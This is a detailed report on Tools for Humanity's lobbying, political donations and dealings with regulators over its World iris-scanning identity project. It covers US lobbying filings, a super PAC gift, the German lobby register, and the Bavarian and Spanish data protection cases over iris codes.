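# Tools for Humanity's lobbying and government relations in the United States and abroad

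## The company, what it needs from governments, and its policy staff

Tools for Humanity (TFH) is a private technology company in San Francisco. It develops World, a project that scans people's irises to establish that each account belongs to a different person, and that gives many of those people a cryptocurrency. Alex Blania and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, founded the company in 2019 (Birchall, *How to save the internet*, 2026). Blania is its chief executive. Altman is its chairman, a title that Schwartz reported in *Sam Altman's role 'not expected to change' at eyeball-scanning crypto startup Worldcoin* (2023) and the trade site HRKatha reported in June 2026. Biometric Update reported that the project changed its name from Worldcoin to World in October 2024.

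Enrolment starts at the Orb, a sphere about the size of a football. The Orb photographs a person's face and eyes, and software reduces the pattern of the iris to a code. The person then receives a World ID, a digital credential that stays on their phone. A dating app or a ticket seller can accept the credential as evidence that an account belongs to a real and unique person, without asking for a name. World (2025) says the Orb is meant to "tell people apart from one another without knowing who someone is". The general term for such evidence is proof of personhood, though the company prefers "proof of human". Uniqueness is the hard part to establish, because the system has to compare each new code with earlier ones to tell whether a person is enrolling for the first time. Something derived from each eye therefore has to be kept somewhere in the system, and this has caused much of the company's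 trouble with privacy authorities.

Many of those who enrol also receive WLD, World's token. Tools for Humanity counts about 18 million verified people and 932 million tokens distributed, or roughly 52 tokens per person. At 27 cents each, the average price in one recent bulk sale, those tokens are worth about $14. That is a small sum in San Francisco but a more significant one in some of the other places where the Orb has been used.

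The seller in that transaction was the World Foundation, a separate non-profit that oversees the project and its token. According to Biometric Update's company profile, *Tools for Humanity*, TFH built the early system and handed stewardship to the Foundation shortly before the public launch in July 2023. TFH still provides services to the Foundation and operates World App, the wallet in which most people keep their World ID and tokens. According to Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol*, the Foundation controls the token treasury and uses WLD, where it can, to pay the people who run Orbs and to make grants. The Foundation also sells tokens for cash through a subsidiary, World Assets, which Biometric Update reported sold $65 million worth to four private buyers, with part of the money meant for making more Orbs.

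Andreessen Horowitz, Bain Capital Crypto, Khosla Ventures and Blockchain Capital are among the firms that have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in TFH, and the data company PitchBook has valued it at around $2.5 billion, according to the technology site TechSpot. TFH also has the engineers and policy staff, while the Foundation has the tokens. Officials who want to stop the scanning have tended to act against TFH.

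### Three bodies of law

Biometric privacy law is the most immediate constraint. People cannot change their iris patterns after a leak, and many privacy statutes allow a company to collect such data only with the person's free and informed consent. A regulator may well ask whether consent is free when it comes with a payment. An order to stop collecting data hurts the company most. In October 2025 the National Privacy Commission of the Philippines ordered TFH to halt all its data processing in the country, and World said it would appeal. Less than two weeks later Biometric Update reported that Colombia's competition regulator, citing data protection failures, had ordered an "immediate and permanent" closure. World had recently opened a centre in Bogotá, its largest anywhere. South Korea, by contrast, fined the company $830,000. A company with TFH's funding can pay such a fine and keep scanning,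 but a stop order leaves it with premises, staff and Orbs it cannot use.

Crypto and securities law governs the token, WLD. A security is an investment such as a share, and anyone who sells one to the public normally has to register the offer and publish information about it, or qualify for an exemption. The key decision is whether a regulator treats WLD as a security. If it does, exchanges have a reason not to list the token, people who enrol find it harder to sell, and the Foundation's treasury is worth less. A favourable ruling has the opposite effects. The consequences can be large, as in the United States, where World did not offer WLD until May 2025, almost two years after its July 2023 launch. It then opened in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville and San Francisco and planned to deploy as many as 7,500 Orbs. Regulators can also affect the token by acting against businesses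 that handle it, as Thailand's securities commission did when it raided a WLD exchange service in October 2025.

Digital identity rules settle which credentials a bank, a public office or a website may rely on when it checks a customer. Here the company mostly needs governments to act, whereas in the other two fields it would often be content for them to do nothing. A government could help TFH a great deal by allowing banks to count a privately issued credential towards their identity checks. Andreessen Horowitz, one of TFH's investors, made a related case to the American government in October 2025, when it urged reform of the rules for financial institutions and stressed the value of decentralised digital identity for crypto. In Australia, businesses can apply to join the national digital ID system from 1 December, according to news that appears beside Biometric Update's *World shifts from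 crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*, though this opening is not specific to World.

This is awkward for TFH because bank rules generally require the bank to know who the customer is, and World's selling point is that a World ID does not reveal that. Permission to use private credentials would therefore not be enough by itself. Either the rules would have to recognise being one real human as a fact worth proving separately from a name, or World would have to add other documents to the credential, making it more like the ordinary digital identity World set out to avoid.

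### Building a policy team

TFH had no chief policy officer for its first five years. It created the post in November 2024 and appointed Nick Pickles, who had been head of global affairs at X, formerly Twitter, until that September. Voice of America (2024) carried a Reuters report that highlighted his move from Elon Musk's company to one of Musk's rivals.

Pickles had done similar work at Twitter, where he joined the London office in 2014. He testified before the US Senate's commerce committee in 2019 and answered questions from British MPs about hateful content in January 2021. After Musk bought the company and much of senior management left, Pickles took over the global public policy job and became vice president of global affairs in 2023. He was reportedly X's spokesman in its disputes with several governments, including Brazil's, according to Silicon UK's *Former Policy Boss At X, Nick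 Pickles, Joins Sam Altman Venture*. Before Twitter, he ran a British civil society group that campaigned on privacy, according to London Tech Week's speaker profile, *Nick Pickles*. That job matters most here because it would have made it easy for him to anticipate what a data protection authority might say about an iris scanner.

Tools for Humanity treated government relations as part of its expansion and expected to need it nearly everywhere. According to the company's announcement, which The Star's *Tools for Humanity welcomes new chief policy officer* reproduced at length, Pickles would report to Blania and lead a team that dealt with regulators, policymakers and civil society groups in order to "rapidly scale World around the globe". He would add experienced policy staff in Asia, Africa, Europe, the Middle East and both Americas.

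The same announcement promoted Damien Kieran, who had joined earlier in 2024 as chief privacy officer, to chief privacy and chief legal officer. Kieran had also worked at Twitter, where he led the data protection team and served as deputy general counsel, before becoming general counsel of BeReal, a photo-sharing app. He led the team that worked with regulators and officials worldwide on compliance, according to *Damien Kieran*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Roughly, Pickles dealt with what the rules should be and Kieran with whether the company was following them, but their work must have overlapped a good deal, since a privacy commissioner with an open investigation would have had reason to talk to both. Kieran also spoke for the company in public. When World came to Britain in June 2025, he told Fortune (2025) that Orbs would go into shopping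 malls and high streets, and later into shops where people could use them unassisted, like a cash machine.

Two job advertisements describe the American side in more detail. The first, Tools for Humanity's *Director of Government Relations & Policy, US & Canada* (2025), was posted on 10 January 2025, less than two months after Pickles's appointment. The director would work in Washington and report to Pickles, with an estimated salary of $250,000 to $280,000 plus long-term incentives. Applicants needed at least ten years' experience. The director would build relationships with government officials, work with trade associations and non-profit groups, lead outreach to federal and state bodies concerned with digital governance, and keep senior executives informed about politics. The job also included managing outside consultants, so TFH evidently meant from the start to combine its own staff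 with hired help, and it did hire outside lobbyists in Washington.

The officials were to hear about "the responsible use of digital identity solutions". The list of duties mentions digital identity repeatedly, while the only reference to crypto is in the standard paragraph about the company, which mentions "the free flow of digital assets". The preferred qualifications are in digital identity and data privacy, not securities or token regulation. The company wanted an identity specialist in Washington, though it may still have cared about crypto law, which it could have left to its lawyers or consultants. A second copy of Tools for Humanity's *Director of Government Relations & Policy, US & Canada*, on the jobs site Built In LA, has the same duties and salary and is labeled "reposted".

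The second post was more junior. Tools for Humanity's *Senior Manager, US State and Local Government Relations & Policy* (2025) dates from 27 June 2025, about eight weeks after the American launch, and offered $190,000 to $220,000 to someone with seven years' experience. Much of the wording repeats the January advertisement, but this person would deal with state and local policymakers and help write the company's positions on privacy as well as digital identity. State law had become a practical matter by then because Orbs were operating in six American cities. Several states, including Illinois and Texas, have their own biometric privacy laws.

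### Departures, layoffs and a smaller map

The legal half of this arrangement lasted little more than a year. *Leadership Changes at Tools for Humanity and Their Implications* (Miller, 2026) reported on 10 February 2026 that Kieran had left, along with Adrian Ludwig, the chief architect and head of information security. Miller says the two exits caused a wave of further resignations, but Gizmodo's *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman’s Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup*, which draws on Business Insider, reports that the heads of protocol research, people, talent and device product left first. Gizmodo's version is better sourced. A former employee told Business Insider that problems with culture and leadership were partly to blame for the departures, but this is one person's account and does not explain why Kieran in particular left. Kieran was in charge of regulatory compliance, and he left within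 months of the orders in the Philippines and Colombia.

On 8 June 2026, Tools for Humanity, which then employed more than 500 people, announced layoffs in an email to staff, describing them as "changes to some roles and teams across the company". It did not disclose how many people would lose their jobs, and the wording does not show whether any of them worked on policy.

Within days, TFH published a new strategy, "The Simple Plan", which helped explain the cuts. Businesses whose applications check a user's World ID would now pay a fee, while the service stayed free for users. TFH would reduce its presence in most of its foreign markets and concentrate on the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Within the United States, it would start with San Francisco and New York and seek deals with financial institutions and consumer brands. Biometric Update noted that the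 plan drops the founders' earlier talk of a universal basic income paid in Worldcoin. In April, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) had already reported new or wider integrations with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta and Shopify. The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents* describes the same change in crypto terms, as the winding down of growth through token rewards.

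This nearly reversed the instructions the policy staff had received in November 2024. The company had planned policy teams on almost every continent and was now choosing five countries. The retreat takes it out of, or at least further from, a number of places where regulators had resisted it, but not all of them. Biometric Update lists Germany and South Korea, two of the five, among the countries where TFH has met regulatory resistance, along with Spain, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal and Kenya. Presumably the company thinks the business customers in Germany and South Korea are worth the trouble with regulators.

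The new plan also changes how much each of the three bodies of law matters. Selling to banks makes the rules on digital identity more important than when the main task was to get people in front of an Orb. Fewer token rewards should reduce friction with financial regulators, though the change is easy to overstate because WLD still funds a good part of the project. On 24 July 2026, about six weeks after the layoffs, Dina (2026) reported in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that the crypto investor Pantera Capital had led another sale by the Foundation. World also still needs permission to use biometrics. It released a World ID app in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but proof of human still requires a visit to an Orb (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*).

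Pickles stayed at TFH after Kieran left. *Can This Orb Kill AI Bots?* (Bateman and Pickles, 2026), a podcast episode, introduces him as TFH's chief policy officer. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, published it on 1 May 2026, five weeks before the June layoffs. The available evidence gives no sign that he has left since. Neither Gizmodo nor TechSpot mentions him in its report of the layoffs, and a change in the names TFH lists in the German lobby register would not show that he had left, since he could stop representing the company in Berlin and keep the same job.

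## Washington: lobbyists, a political donation, and positions on crypto and digital identity

On 30 April 2025, Tools for Humanity announced that people in the United States could scan their irises at an Orb and receive WLD in return. The project had withheld the token from Americans until then because of worries about regulation, according to Weiss (2025) in *Americans can finally scan their eyeballs for crypto in return*. In a letter published with the 2023 launch, Altman and Blania wrote that people would receive WLD "where laws allow". They hoped that in places with less clear rules, such as the United States, "steps will be taken so more people can benefit from both" the token and World ID.

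Weiss thinks this probably refers to the crackdown on crypto under President Biden and Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces securities law. Gensler resigned when Donald Trump took office in January 2025. By the end of April, the SEC had dropped its cases against Coinbase, Kraken, Ripple and several other crypto firms, and the Justice Department had disbanded a crypto investigations unit. The exchange OKX and the lender Nexo also announced returns to the American market that April, so TFH was one of several companies that drew the same conclusion.

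By then, mostly enforcement had changed. TFH could offer WLD to Americans with much less fear of a lawsuit, but it did not yet have the clear rules its founders had hoped for. The SEC can drop a lawsuit without deciding that a token is not a security, and a later chair could bring new cases.

TFH's own work in Washington began before the launch. It advertised for a director of government relations on 10 January 2025, gave $5 million to a pro-Trump political committee on 14 January, and had an outside lobbying firm from 1 April.

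### The lobbying filings

Firms that lobby the federal government must register each client under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) and report every quarter on the issues, the offices they contacted and their income from the client. TwinLogic Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2025) for TFH took effect on 1 April 2025. Elizabeth Frazee, the firm's founder, signed it on 21 April, nine days before the launch announcement. She described the client's business as "Providing technology tools, digital IDs" and listed the issues as digital identification and privacy, and artificial intelligence. From the LDA's general categories, she chose computer industry and consumer issues, but not the category for financial institutions and securities.

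All three registered lobbyists had worked for Congress. Frazee had been legislative director to Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican and former chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, and press secretary to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Greg Barnes had been a counsel on the Judiciary Committee, and Matthew Plaster had worked for the Senate's commerce committee and advised Senator Capito on broadband. Their experience is well suited to lobbying on privacy or consumer protection, but none of them lists a job with the banking or agriculture committees, which oversee the main regulators of crypto.

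TwinLogic is a small firm with a technology practice. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reports that its clients also include X Corp., Pickles's former employer, which may be how TFH found the firm. More than 30% of TwinLogic's federal lobbying revenue came from clients in AI or with AI among their policy priorities. Lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first three quarters of 2025, though some of those fees also covered other subjects. One industry lobbyist told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had worked on tech policy had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist. The mention of AI in TFH's registration is therefore weak evidence by itself of a focus on AI, although the company does have a real argument about AI, since proof of personhood becomes more useful as software gets better at passing for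 people.

TwinLogic Strategies' *Lobbying Report* (2026), for January to March 2026, is very probably the firm's report on its work for TFH. It lists Frazee, Barnes and Plaster and the same two general categories, and its first issue is "Proof of Personhood and Digital Identification". X Corp. might also be interested in proof of personhood because of bots, but the combination of issues fits TFH's registration much better. In the report's Senate number, 400493431-66213, the first half identifies TwinLogic and the second half identifies the client.

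This report adds proof of personhood, cybersecurity, and the prevention of scams and fraud. It also adds a fourth lobbyist, Troy Stock, who had run the staff of a House oversight subcommittee on information technology and had been policy counsel to the Senate Republican Policy Committee. He is listed only under consumer issues. TwinLogic had lobbied both houses of Congress, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and National Economic Council, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the Commerce Department, including its International Trade Administration.

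That list doesn't establish that the campaign had spread, because a registration form has no space for the offices a firm contacts. TwinLogic may have been contacting the same ones since April 2025. The two filings show growth only in that the issues listed became more specific and one lobbyist was added. They are not evidence that TFH was paying more. A registration states no fee, and Bloomberg Government names TFH as a client without giving an amount.

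The FTC is an obvious agency to lobby because it handles consumer fraud and much of federal privacy enforcement. The International Trade Administration is less obvious. It helps American companies that run into obstacles abroad, and TFH may have wanted American officials to take up its case after regulators in the Philippines and Colombia ordered World to stop operating a few months earlier. Another possible reason is that the agency administers the American side of the arrangement under which companies move personal data from Europe to the United States. TwinLogic's entry does not show which reason is correct.

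The SEC and the Treasury are both missing. The Treasury's absence is more interesting because its rules shape how banks identify their customers, and within a few months TFH named financial institutions among the customers it most wanted. If TFH was working on those rules in early 2026, it was not doing so by having TwinLogic lobby the Treasury.

These filings may well understate TFH's lobbying. They show that TwinLogic began in April, but TFH may have lobbied earlier through another firm, which would have filed separately. TFH's own staff could also do a good deal of lobbying without registering. The LDA covers an employee only if, among other conditions, lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their time for that employer over a quarter. A director who mostly manages consultants and briefs executives could stay below that threshold.

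The law also applies only to federal lobbying. TFH advertised for a state and local manager in June 2025, and any lobbying by that person would appear in the states' own registers. Such work could matter a good deal to an iris-scanning company, and it was not clear that federal action would make it unnecessary. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his administration's policy, Bloomberg Government reported, but the biometric privacy laws of Illinois and Texas are older and cover iris scans whether or not AI is involved.

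### Five million dollars for MAGA Inc.

MAGA Inc. is the main super PAC supporting Trump. A super PAC may raise unlimited sums to spend independently of candidates, and companies may give to one directly, although federal law bars them from giving to a candidate's own committee, as the news outlet NOTUS explains. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025), filed with the Federal Election Commission on 31 July 2025, lists a $5,000,000 gift from Tools for Humanity Corporation, the same legal name as in the lobbying registration. The gift is dated 14 January 2025, six days before Trump's inauguration. The entry is labeled "non-contribution", as are the other donors' entries.

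MAGA Inc. raised $198.9 million between the November 2024 election and the end of June 2025, according to *Unprecedented Big Money Surge for Super PAC Tied to Trump* (2025) by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favours limits on political money. TFH gave $5 million, or 2.5% of the total. The Brennan Center lists five other donors at the same amount, including Elon Musk, the crypto company Blockchain.com and United Healthcare Services. Only three gave more: the pipeline company Energy Transfer and its chairman with a combined $25 million, the investor Jeff Yass with $16 million, and Crypto.com with $10 million.

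The $5 million gift was probably much larger than what TFH spends on lobbying. OpenAI, which lobbies separately from TFH, spent $1.02 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and paid its four outside firms between $50,000 and $150,000 each that quarter, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on the federal government. If TwinLogic's fee is in that range, $5 million would pay for at least eight years of its work.

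Critics see the whole donor list as an attempt to buy favour. Public Citizen's *Trump’s MAGA Inc. SuperPAC Donor List is Littered with Corporate and Billionaire* (2025) counts 58 donors of $1 million or more in the first half of 2025 and $41.7 million from crypto companies, executives and investors. Jon Golinger, the consumer group's democracy advocate, compared the fundraising to "a legalized shakedown", which blames the recipient at least as much as the donors. He does not single out TFH, but the Brennan Center names it as an example of a big donor and concludes that wealthy donors appear to be using the super PAC to "curry favor with the Trump administration".

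The way MAGA Inc. operates gives this reading some support. Trump cannot run again, and the committee had spent only $4.6 million by the end of June 2025, leaving $196.1 million in the bank. A company that mainly wanted to influence an election could have spent its money better elsewhere. NOTUS also reports that MAGA Inc. held dinners with Trump for at least $1 million a plate.

TFH does not appear to have publicly explained its gift. Altman did explain the $1 million of his own money that he gave to Trump's inaugural fund in December 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that Trump "will lead our country into the age of AI" and that he was eager to support this. Meta had given the same amount a day earlier, and Amazon planned to. Altman's reason concerns AI and the American lead in it, which fits OpenAI better than TFH's iris-scanning business, so it would be a mistake to treat it as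 TFH's explanation too.

Later accounts have not always distinguished between the two gifts. The Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) names Altman among the AI interests that had given "millions more to the super PAC and the inauguration fund". MAGA Inc.'s list of donors for the first half of 2025 does not include his name. Unless he gave later in the year, the Brennan Center is presumably counting TFH's $5 million as his.

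The donation's timing is suggestive but does not prove much. TFH donated three and a half months before it launched in the United States, where federal policy had kept out its token, and the incoming president was about to change that policy. The new administration very likely knew about the donation, although the public did not learn of it until three months after the launch. According to the Brennan Center, Meredith O'Rourke, who raises money for several of Trump's projects, reportedly updates him on who has donated.

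The timing of TFH's donation was not unusual, however. The crypto custodian BitGo gave MAGA Inc. $1 million on 9 January, and the wallet maker Exodus gave the same amount on the 13th. United Healthcare gave its $5 million on the same day as TFH, and the chip maker AMD gave $1 million. This looks like a general rush to donate before the inauguration, and TFH may have joined it simply because other companies were giving.

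More importantly, the change that let TFH launch was the SEC's retreat from crypto enforcement across the industry, which would very likely have happened without TFH's $5 million donation. Crypto.com is a stronger case for the critics. It sued the SEC in October 2024 over the treatment of its tokens, gave $10 million in February 2025, and learned in March that the agency would not pursue enforcement. Even this sequence is not proof, because the SEC was dropping many other cases. There is no comparable decision for TFH. Neither the Brennan Center nor Public Citizen identifies a US investigation of TFH that ended, or a contract it won, after the donation.

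Political Wire's *Who Is Cutting $1 Million Checks to MAGA Inc* (2026) quotes CNN's verdict on the donors in general: "The evidence is circumstantial, but the list is long." By then donations had passed $340 million in total. The evidence about TFH is thinner, and hard to separate from Altman's other business. The Revolving Door Project notes that Altman attended a donor dinner Trump hosted at Mar-a-Lago in March 2025, about a month before World's American launch. But he had also given to the inaugural fund, and the day after the inauguration he had joined Trump to announce Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. He would have had access to the president without TFH's money. My best guess is that TFH was paying for general goodwill, which is legal and would be very difficult to trace to any single result.

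### What TFH wanted from the rules

The LDA requires lobbyists to disclose the subjects they lobby on but not the positions they take. TwinLogic's filings therefore show that TFH wanted officials to hear about proof of personhood, but not what it wanted them to do. TFH could have been asking for a federal standard, for permission to use World ID in official identity checks, or simply for officials to know that the product existed. The filings also do not mention age checks, for which a credential like World ID might be useful.

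Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said on 5 March 2025 that lawmakers in both parties had long resisted digital identity because they confused it with a national ID system. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Warms to Digital IDs as Fraud, Privacy Concerns Grow* (2025), he had been telling colleagues that "you actually cannot solve privacy until you solve digital identity", and more of them were starting to agree. TwinLogic registered to lobby for TFH less than a month later, listing digital identification and privacy as its first issue.

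World ID's anonymity addresses the old objection fairly directly, but Congress could still come to support digital identity in a way that hurts TFH. If the government gave everyone a secure digital ID, websites could use it to limit each person to one account, perhaps without learning their name, and the iris scan would be less useful. A company in this position would want lawmakers to treat proof of personhood separately from ordinary digital ID. The 2026 report lists the two separately, while the registration listed only digital identification.

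Adding scams and fraud probably made the case more persuasive in Congress, where many members hear from people who have lost money to a fake voice or profile but few hear from voters about proof of personhood. The argument is slightly awkward for TFH because its chairman also runs one of the companies that make convincing fakes cheaper to produce.

On crypto, Altman and Blania asked for little more than clarity in their 2023 letter. They did not say whether they thought WLD was a security or which agency should oversee it. Neither TwinLogic filing lists a crypto issue, although Bloomberg Government describes TFH as "a cryptocurrency enterprise" and the registration took effect in the same month that WLD became available to Americans.

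The most likely reason is that TFH did not need to lobby on crypto itself. Dozens of larger companies were already paying to push for the looser token rules it wanted, and TFH would benefit from whatever they obtained. Some of these companies had ties to TFH. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in TFH, gave MAGA Inc. $3 million in February and March 2025, and the firm has its own lobbyists. No comparable industry is pushing for proof of personhood, so a company that wants Congress to care about it has to make the case largely alone.

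TFH could also have worked on crypto policy through the trade associations its Washington director was supposed to work with, or through the World Foundation. The registration form has a space for any other organisation that pays more than $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and helps to run it, but Frazee left that space blank. The Foundation was therefore not a declared backer of TwinLogic's work, though it could still hire its own lobbyists.

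## Europe: the German lobby register and the data protection authorities

Companies that lobby the Bundestag (Germany's federal parliament) or the federal government must join a public register and report what they spend, who lobbies for them and on which subjects. TFH joined on 12 April 2023 through its German subsidiary, Tools for Humanity GmbH. That was three months before WLD launched and two years before TwinLogic registered to lobby for the company in Washington.

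The first version of the entry, the Bundestag's *Tools for Humanity GmbH* (2023), lists two lobbyists, Sam Sadle and Fabian Bodensteiner. TFH listed its fields of interest as banking and finance, competition law, and a catch-all category for internal security. It reported no spending for 2022 and said it was lobbying for itself and "the broader Worldcoin ecosystem". Two weeks later it joined the Bavarian state parliament's register, where it reported spending of at most 10,000 euros a year, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Auszug aus dem Bayerischen Lobbyregister* (2024).

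The Bundestag's *Tools for Humanity GmbH* (2025) shows that the federal entry had grown to eleven fields by July 2025, including data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection and EU legislation. Some of this growth may reflect disclosure rules rather than broader lobbying. The governing parties had introduced a bill to tighten those rules in June 2023, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lobbyregistergesetzes* (2023). TFH now also described talks with members of parliament and the government about digital identities, cryptocurrencies and blockchain technology, whereas TwinLogic's filings in Washington do not mention crypto.

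For 2025 TFH reported spending between 70,001 and 80,000 euros on lobbying and using the equivalent of 0.30 of a full-time post, or about a day and a half a week. The $5 million it gave to MAGA Inc. is more than fifty times that annual spending. TFH reported identical figures for 2023. It may have lobbied the same amount in both years, even though it appointed its first chief policy officer in between, or someone may have carried the old numbers forward.

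TFH also declared that its lobbying does not currently concern any specific law, new or existing. But the same entry mentions talks about "any need for changes" to the conditions TFH works under, which leaves open the possibility that it will ask for some.

### What changed in the summer of 2026

TFH updated its entry on 17 June 2026, nine days after it announced its layoffs. That version, the Bundestag's *Tools for Humanity GmbH* (2026), lists Nick Pickles as the only lobbyist and the digital trade association Bitkom as the only membership. A year earlier, the entry also listed Bodensteiner and Jannick Preiwisch as lobbyists. TFH changed the entry again on 16 July. The new version, also titled *Tools for Humanity GmbH* (2026), lists Giacomo Mannheimer and Marc Placzek instead of Pickles and no longer lists Bitkom. The spending, staffing and eleven fields are the same in both versions.

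Replacing Pickles is probably the less important change, since a chief policy officer with a worldwide job was an odd choice for sole lobbyist in Berlin. The entry does not include his successors' job titles, so it does not show whether they work in Germany. The Berlin office's contact number still has a Washington area code.

Bitkom's absence is harder to explain, because TFH had just named Germany as one of the five countries it would concentrate on. TFH may have left to save money after the layoffs, the membership may have lapsed, or someone may have omitted it from the form. TFH still described following the work of trade associations as part of its lobbying, although it no longer listed any. It also stated that it uses outside lobbyists, but there is no public record of who they are.

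### Brussels and London

The EU Transparency Register is a database of organisations that try to influence EU policy. A web search turns up no entry for TFH, which is weak evidence that it does not lobby in Brussels. Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), training material for journalists, warns that the register is voluntary, has weak sanctions and misses some lobbying. TFH also lists EU legislation among its interests in Berlin, so it would be a little surprising if it had never spoken to an EU official. It is unclear whether it has met the European Commission or members of the European Parliament.

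In July 2023 Biometric Update listed Britain among the countries whose regulators were scrutinising Worldcoin. TFH has since opened there and made Britain one of its five priority countries, but none of this shows what, if anything, it has asked of British ministers.

### Why the authorities matter more than parliaments

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies to World. Amending it would take years, and TFH has not declared any lobbying to do so. A data protection authority can order a company to stop collecting data or to delete what it has, within weeks if it considers the matter urgent.

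Under the GDPR, a company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with the data protection authority where it has its main European establishment, while the other authorities comment on that authority's draft decisions. For World, this is BayLDA, the Bavarian data protection authority for the private sector, because both TFH and the World Foundation have their European subsidiaries in Bavaria. BayLDA's support would therefore be worth more to TFH than most of what it could get from the Bundestag. The federal lobby register does not cover contacts with state authorities like BayLDA, so the spending TFH reports there probably excludes the cost of its most important dealings with German officials.

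At least one person did both kinds of work. Preiwisch first appears as a TFH lobbyist in January 2024, in the Bundestag's *Tools for Humanity GmbH* (2024). He was also the World Foundation's data protection officer, and that spring he became its spokesman against the Spanish authority.

### Are iris codes personal data?

To catch people who tried to enrol twice, World at first stored the iris code itself, a string of zeros and ones. Software compared each new code with every stored one and counted the positions at which the two differed. If the count was low enough, the codes came from the same person and World refused the enrolment.

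World asked people to consent to the check at their own enrolment. It relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent, to store the code afterwards and compare it with the codes of people who enrolled later. For most of the project's first year, users could not have their codes deleted, because anyone who deleted a code could enrol again, perhaps collect more tokens, and return to a service that had banned them. The Foundation told BayLDA that basing storage on consent would fatally defeat the purpose of World ID.

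But if the codes were not personal data, the GDPR would not apply to them and nobody would have a right to erasure. According to BayLDA (2025), the Foundation argued that they were not personal data. It said it had not linked the codes to names or World IDs, and that nobody could reconstruct an iris from its code. It also said outsiders could not produce a matching code from an ordinary photograph, because that required the Orb's infrared cameras and an unpublished algorithm. The Foundation said it was checking only that someone was human and had not registered before, which it considered different from identifying them. It said it treated the codes as personal data only as a precaution.

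BayLDA answered that a name is only one way of identifying a person. The GDPR also covers data that single somebody out, and World uses the code to do that when it decides whether a particular person may enrol and receive tokens. On this view, it is irrelevant whether anyone can turn the code back into a picture of an eye. BayLDA added that the Foundation could match codes to named people using good enough photographs from social media, which the Foundation disputed on technical grounds. This claim is more doubtful, but BayLDA's main argument does not depend on it, because it is difficult to maintain that a system holds nothing about a person when its whole purpose is to recognise them if they come back.

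In May 2024 World stopped storing whole codes and began splitting each one into two shares. Each share alone looks like a random string of numbers, and restoring the code requires both. TFH's German subsidiary kept one share and the Foundation's German subsidiary, Worldcoin Europe, kept the other. When a new person enrolled, each company compared the new code with its own shares, and TFH combined the two partial results into a final result. The Foundation said that this made the data anonymous, and that its contracts prohibited the two companies from merging the shares and set penalties for doing so.

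BayLDA did not accept this either. Both companies were acting on the Foundation's instructions, so BayLDA considered the arrangement much like one company keeping two databases under two different employees. The Foundation could change its instructions or waive the penalty, and both companies used the same cloud provider, Amazon. More fundamentally, World recognised returning people every day without merging the shares. BayLDA accepted that splitting the codes might make them safer from theft, but not that it exempted them from the GDPR. It suggested that its answer might be different if an independent outsider controlled some of the shares.

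### Redesigns and an appeal in Bavaria

BayLDA opened its investigation in April 2023, the same month TFH joined the lobby registers. Its inspectors visited the project's offices in Erlangen that September, and in December BayLDA told the project that the codes were inadequately protected. The Foundation mostly responded by changing the system while continuing to dispute its legal obligations. It introduced the split codes the day after it replied to BayLDA's first draft decision, and it insisted that it had deleted the old codes voluntarily, without any legal duty.

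On 2 April 2024 World began to let users delete their iris codes. According to the Foundation, this option ended about five weeks later, on 8 May, because the switch to shares had removed all the codes and the Foundation saw no obligation to delete the shares. The company could describe both changes as improvements in privacy, although the second ended users' right to deletion.

In December 2024 BayLDA reprimanded the Foundation for storing the codes unprotected until May 2024. It ordered the Foundation to erase the codes and shares it had collected through its European operation, to obtain explicit consent for storage, and to let people delete their data. If the Foundation ignored every order, it would owe 440,000 euros in penalty payments. It could easily afford that, but BayLDA reserved the right to add fines. BayLDA also ordered the Foundation to stop comparing people with the stored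 data until it complied. This was a much bigger threat, because World needs that comparison to establish that each person is unique.

All these deadlines start only when the decision becomes final, so an appeal delays them. The company had already announced an appeal by 19 December 2024, according to BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024). There is no sign of a court ruling since, and it is unclear whether the appeal is still pending.

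TFH publicly played down the decision. Damien Kieran, then its chief privacy officer, said it concerned old processes the company had discontinued, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*. That is only partly right, because BayLDA's orders cover the shares into which codes were split as well as the old codes. But Kieran was describing a newer system that split each code into three shares, and BayLDA had examined only the version with two.

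### Confrontation and retreat in Spain and Portugal

On 6 March 2024, without waiting for the Bavarian authority, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, ordered TFH to stop collecting data in Spain for up to three months and to block the data it had already collected. AEPD's *The Agency orders a precautionary measure* (2024) cites complaints that the project had gathered data from minors, given people too little information and prevented them from withdrawing consent. The GDPR permits such urgent national measures even when another authority has the leading role.

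TFH went to court the next day. Spain's National Court refused to lift the ban, holding that the protection of personal data outweighed the company's commercial interests, according to JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024). Preiwisch accused the AEPD of "circumventing established procedures" and spreading misleading claims. He also complained that the project's attempts to explain its technology had "gone unanswered for months", as Biometric Update's *Worldcoin fights Spanish regulator’s ban in court* reported. His procedural complaint had some basis, since the investigation in Bavaria was well under way, but it did not persuade the court.

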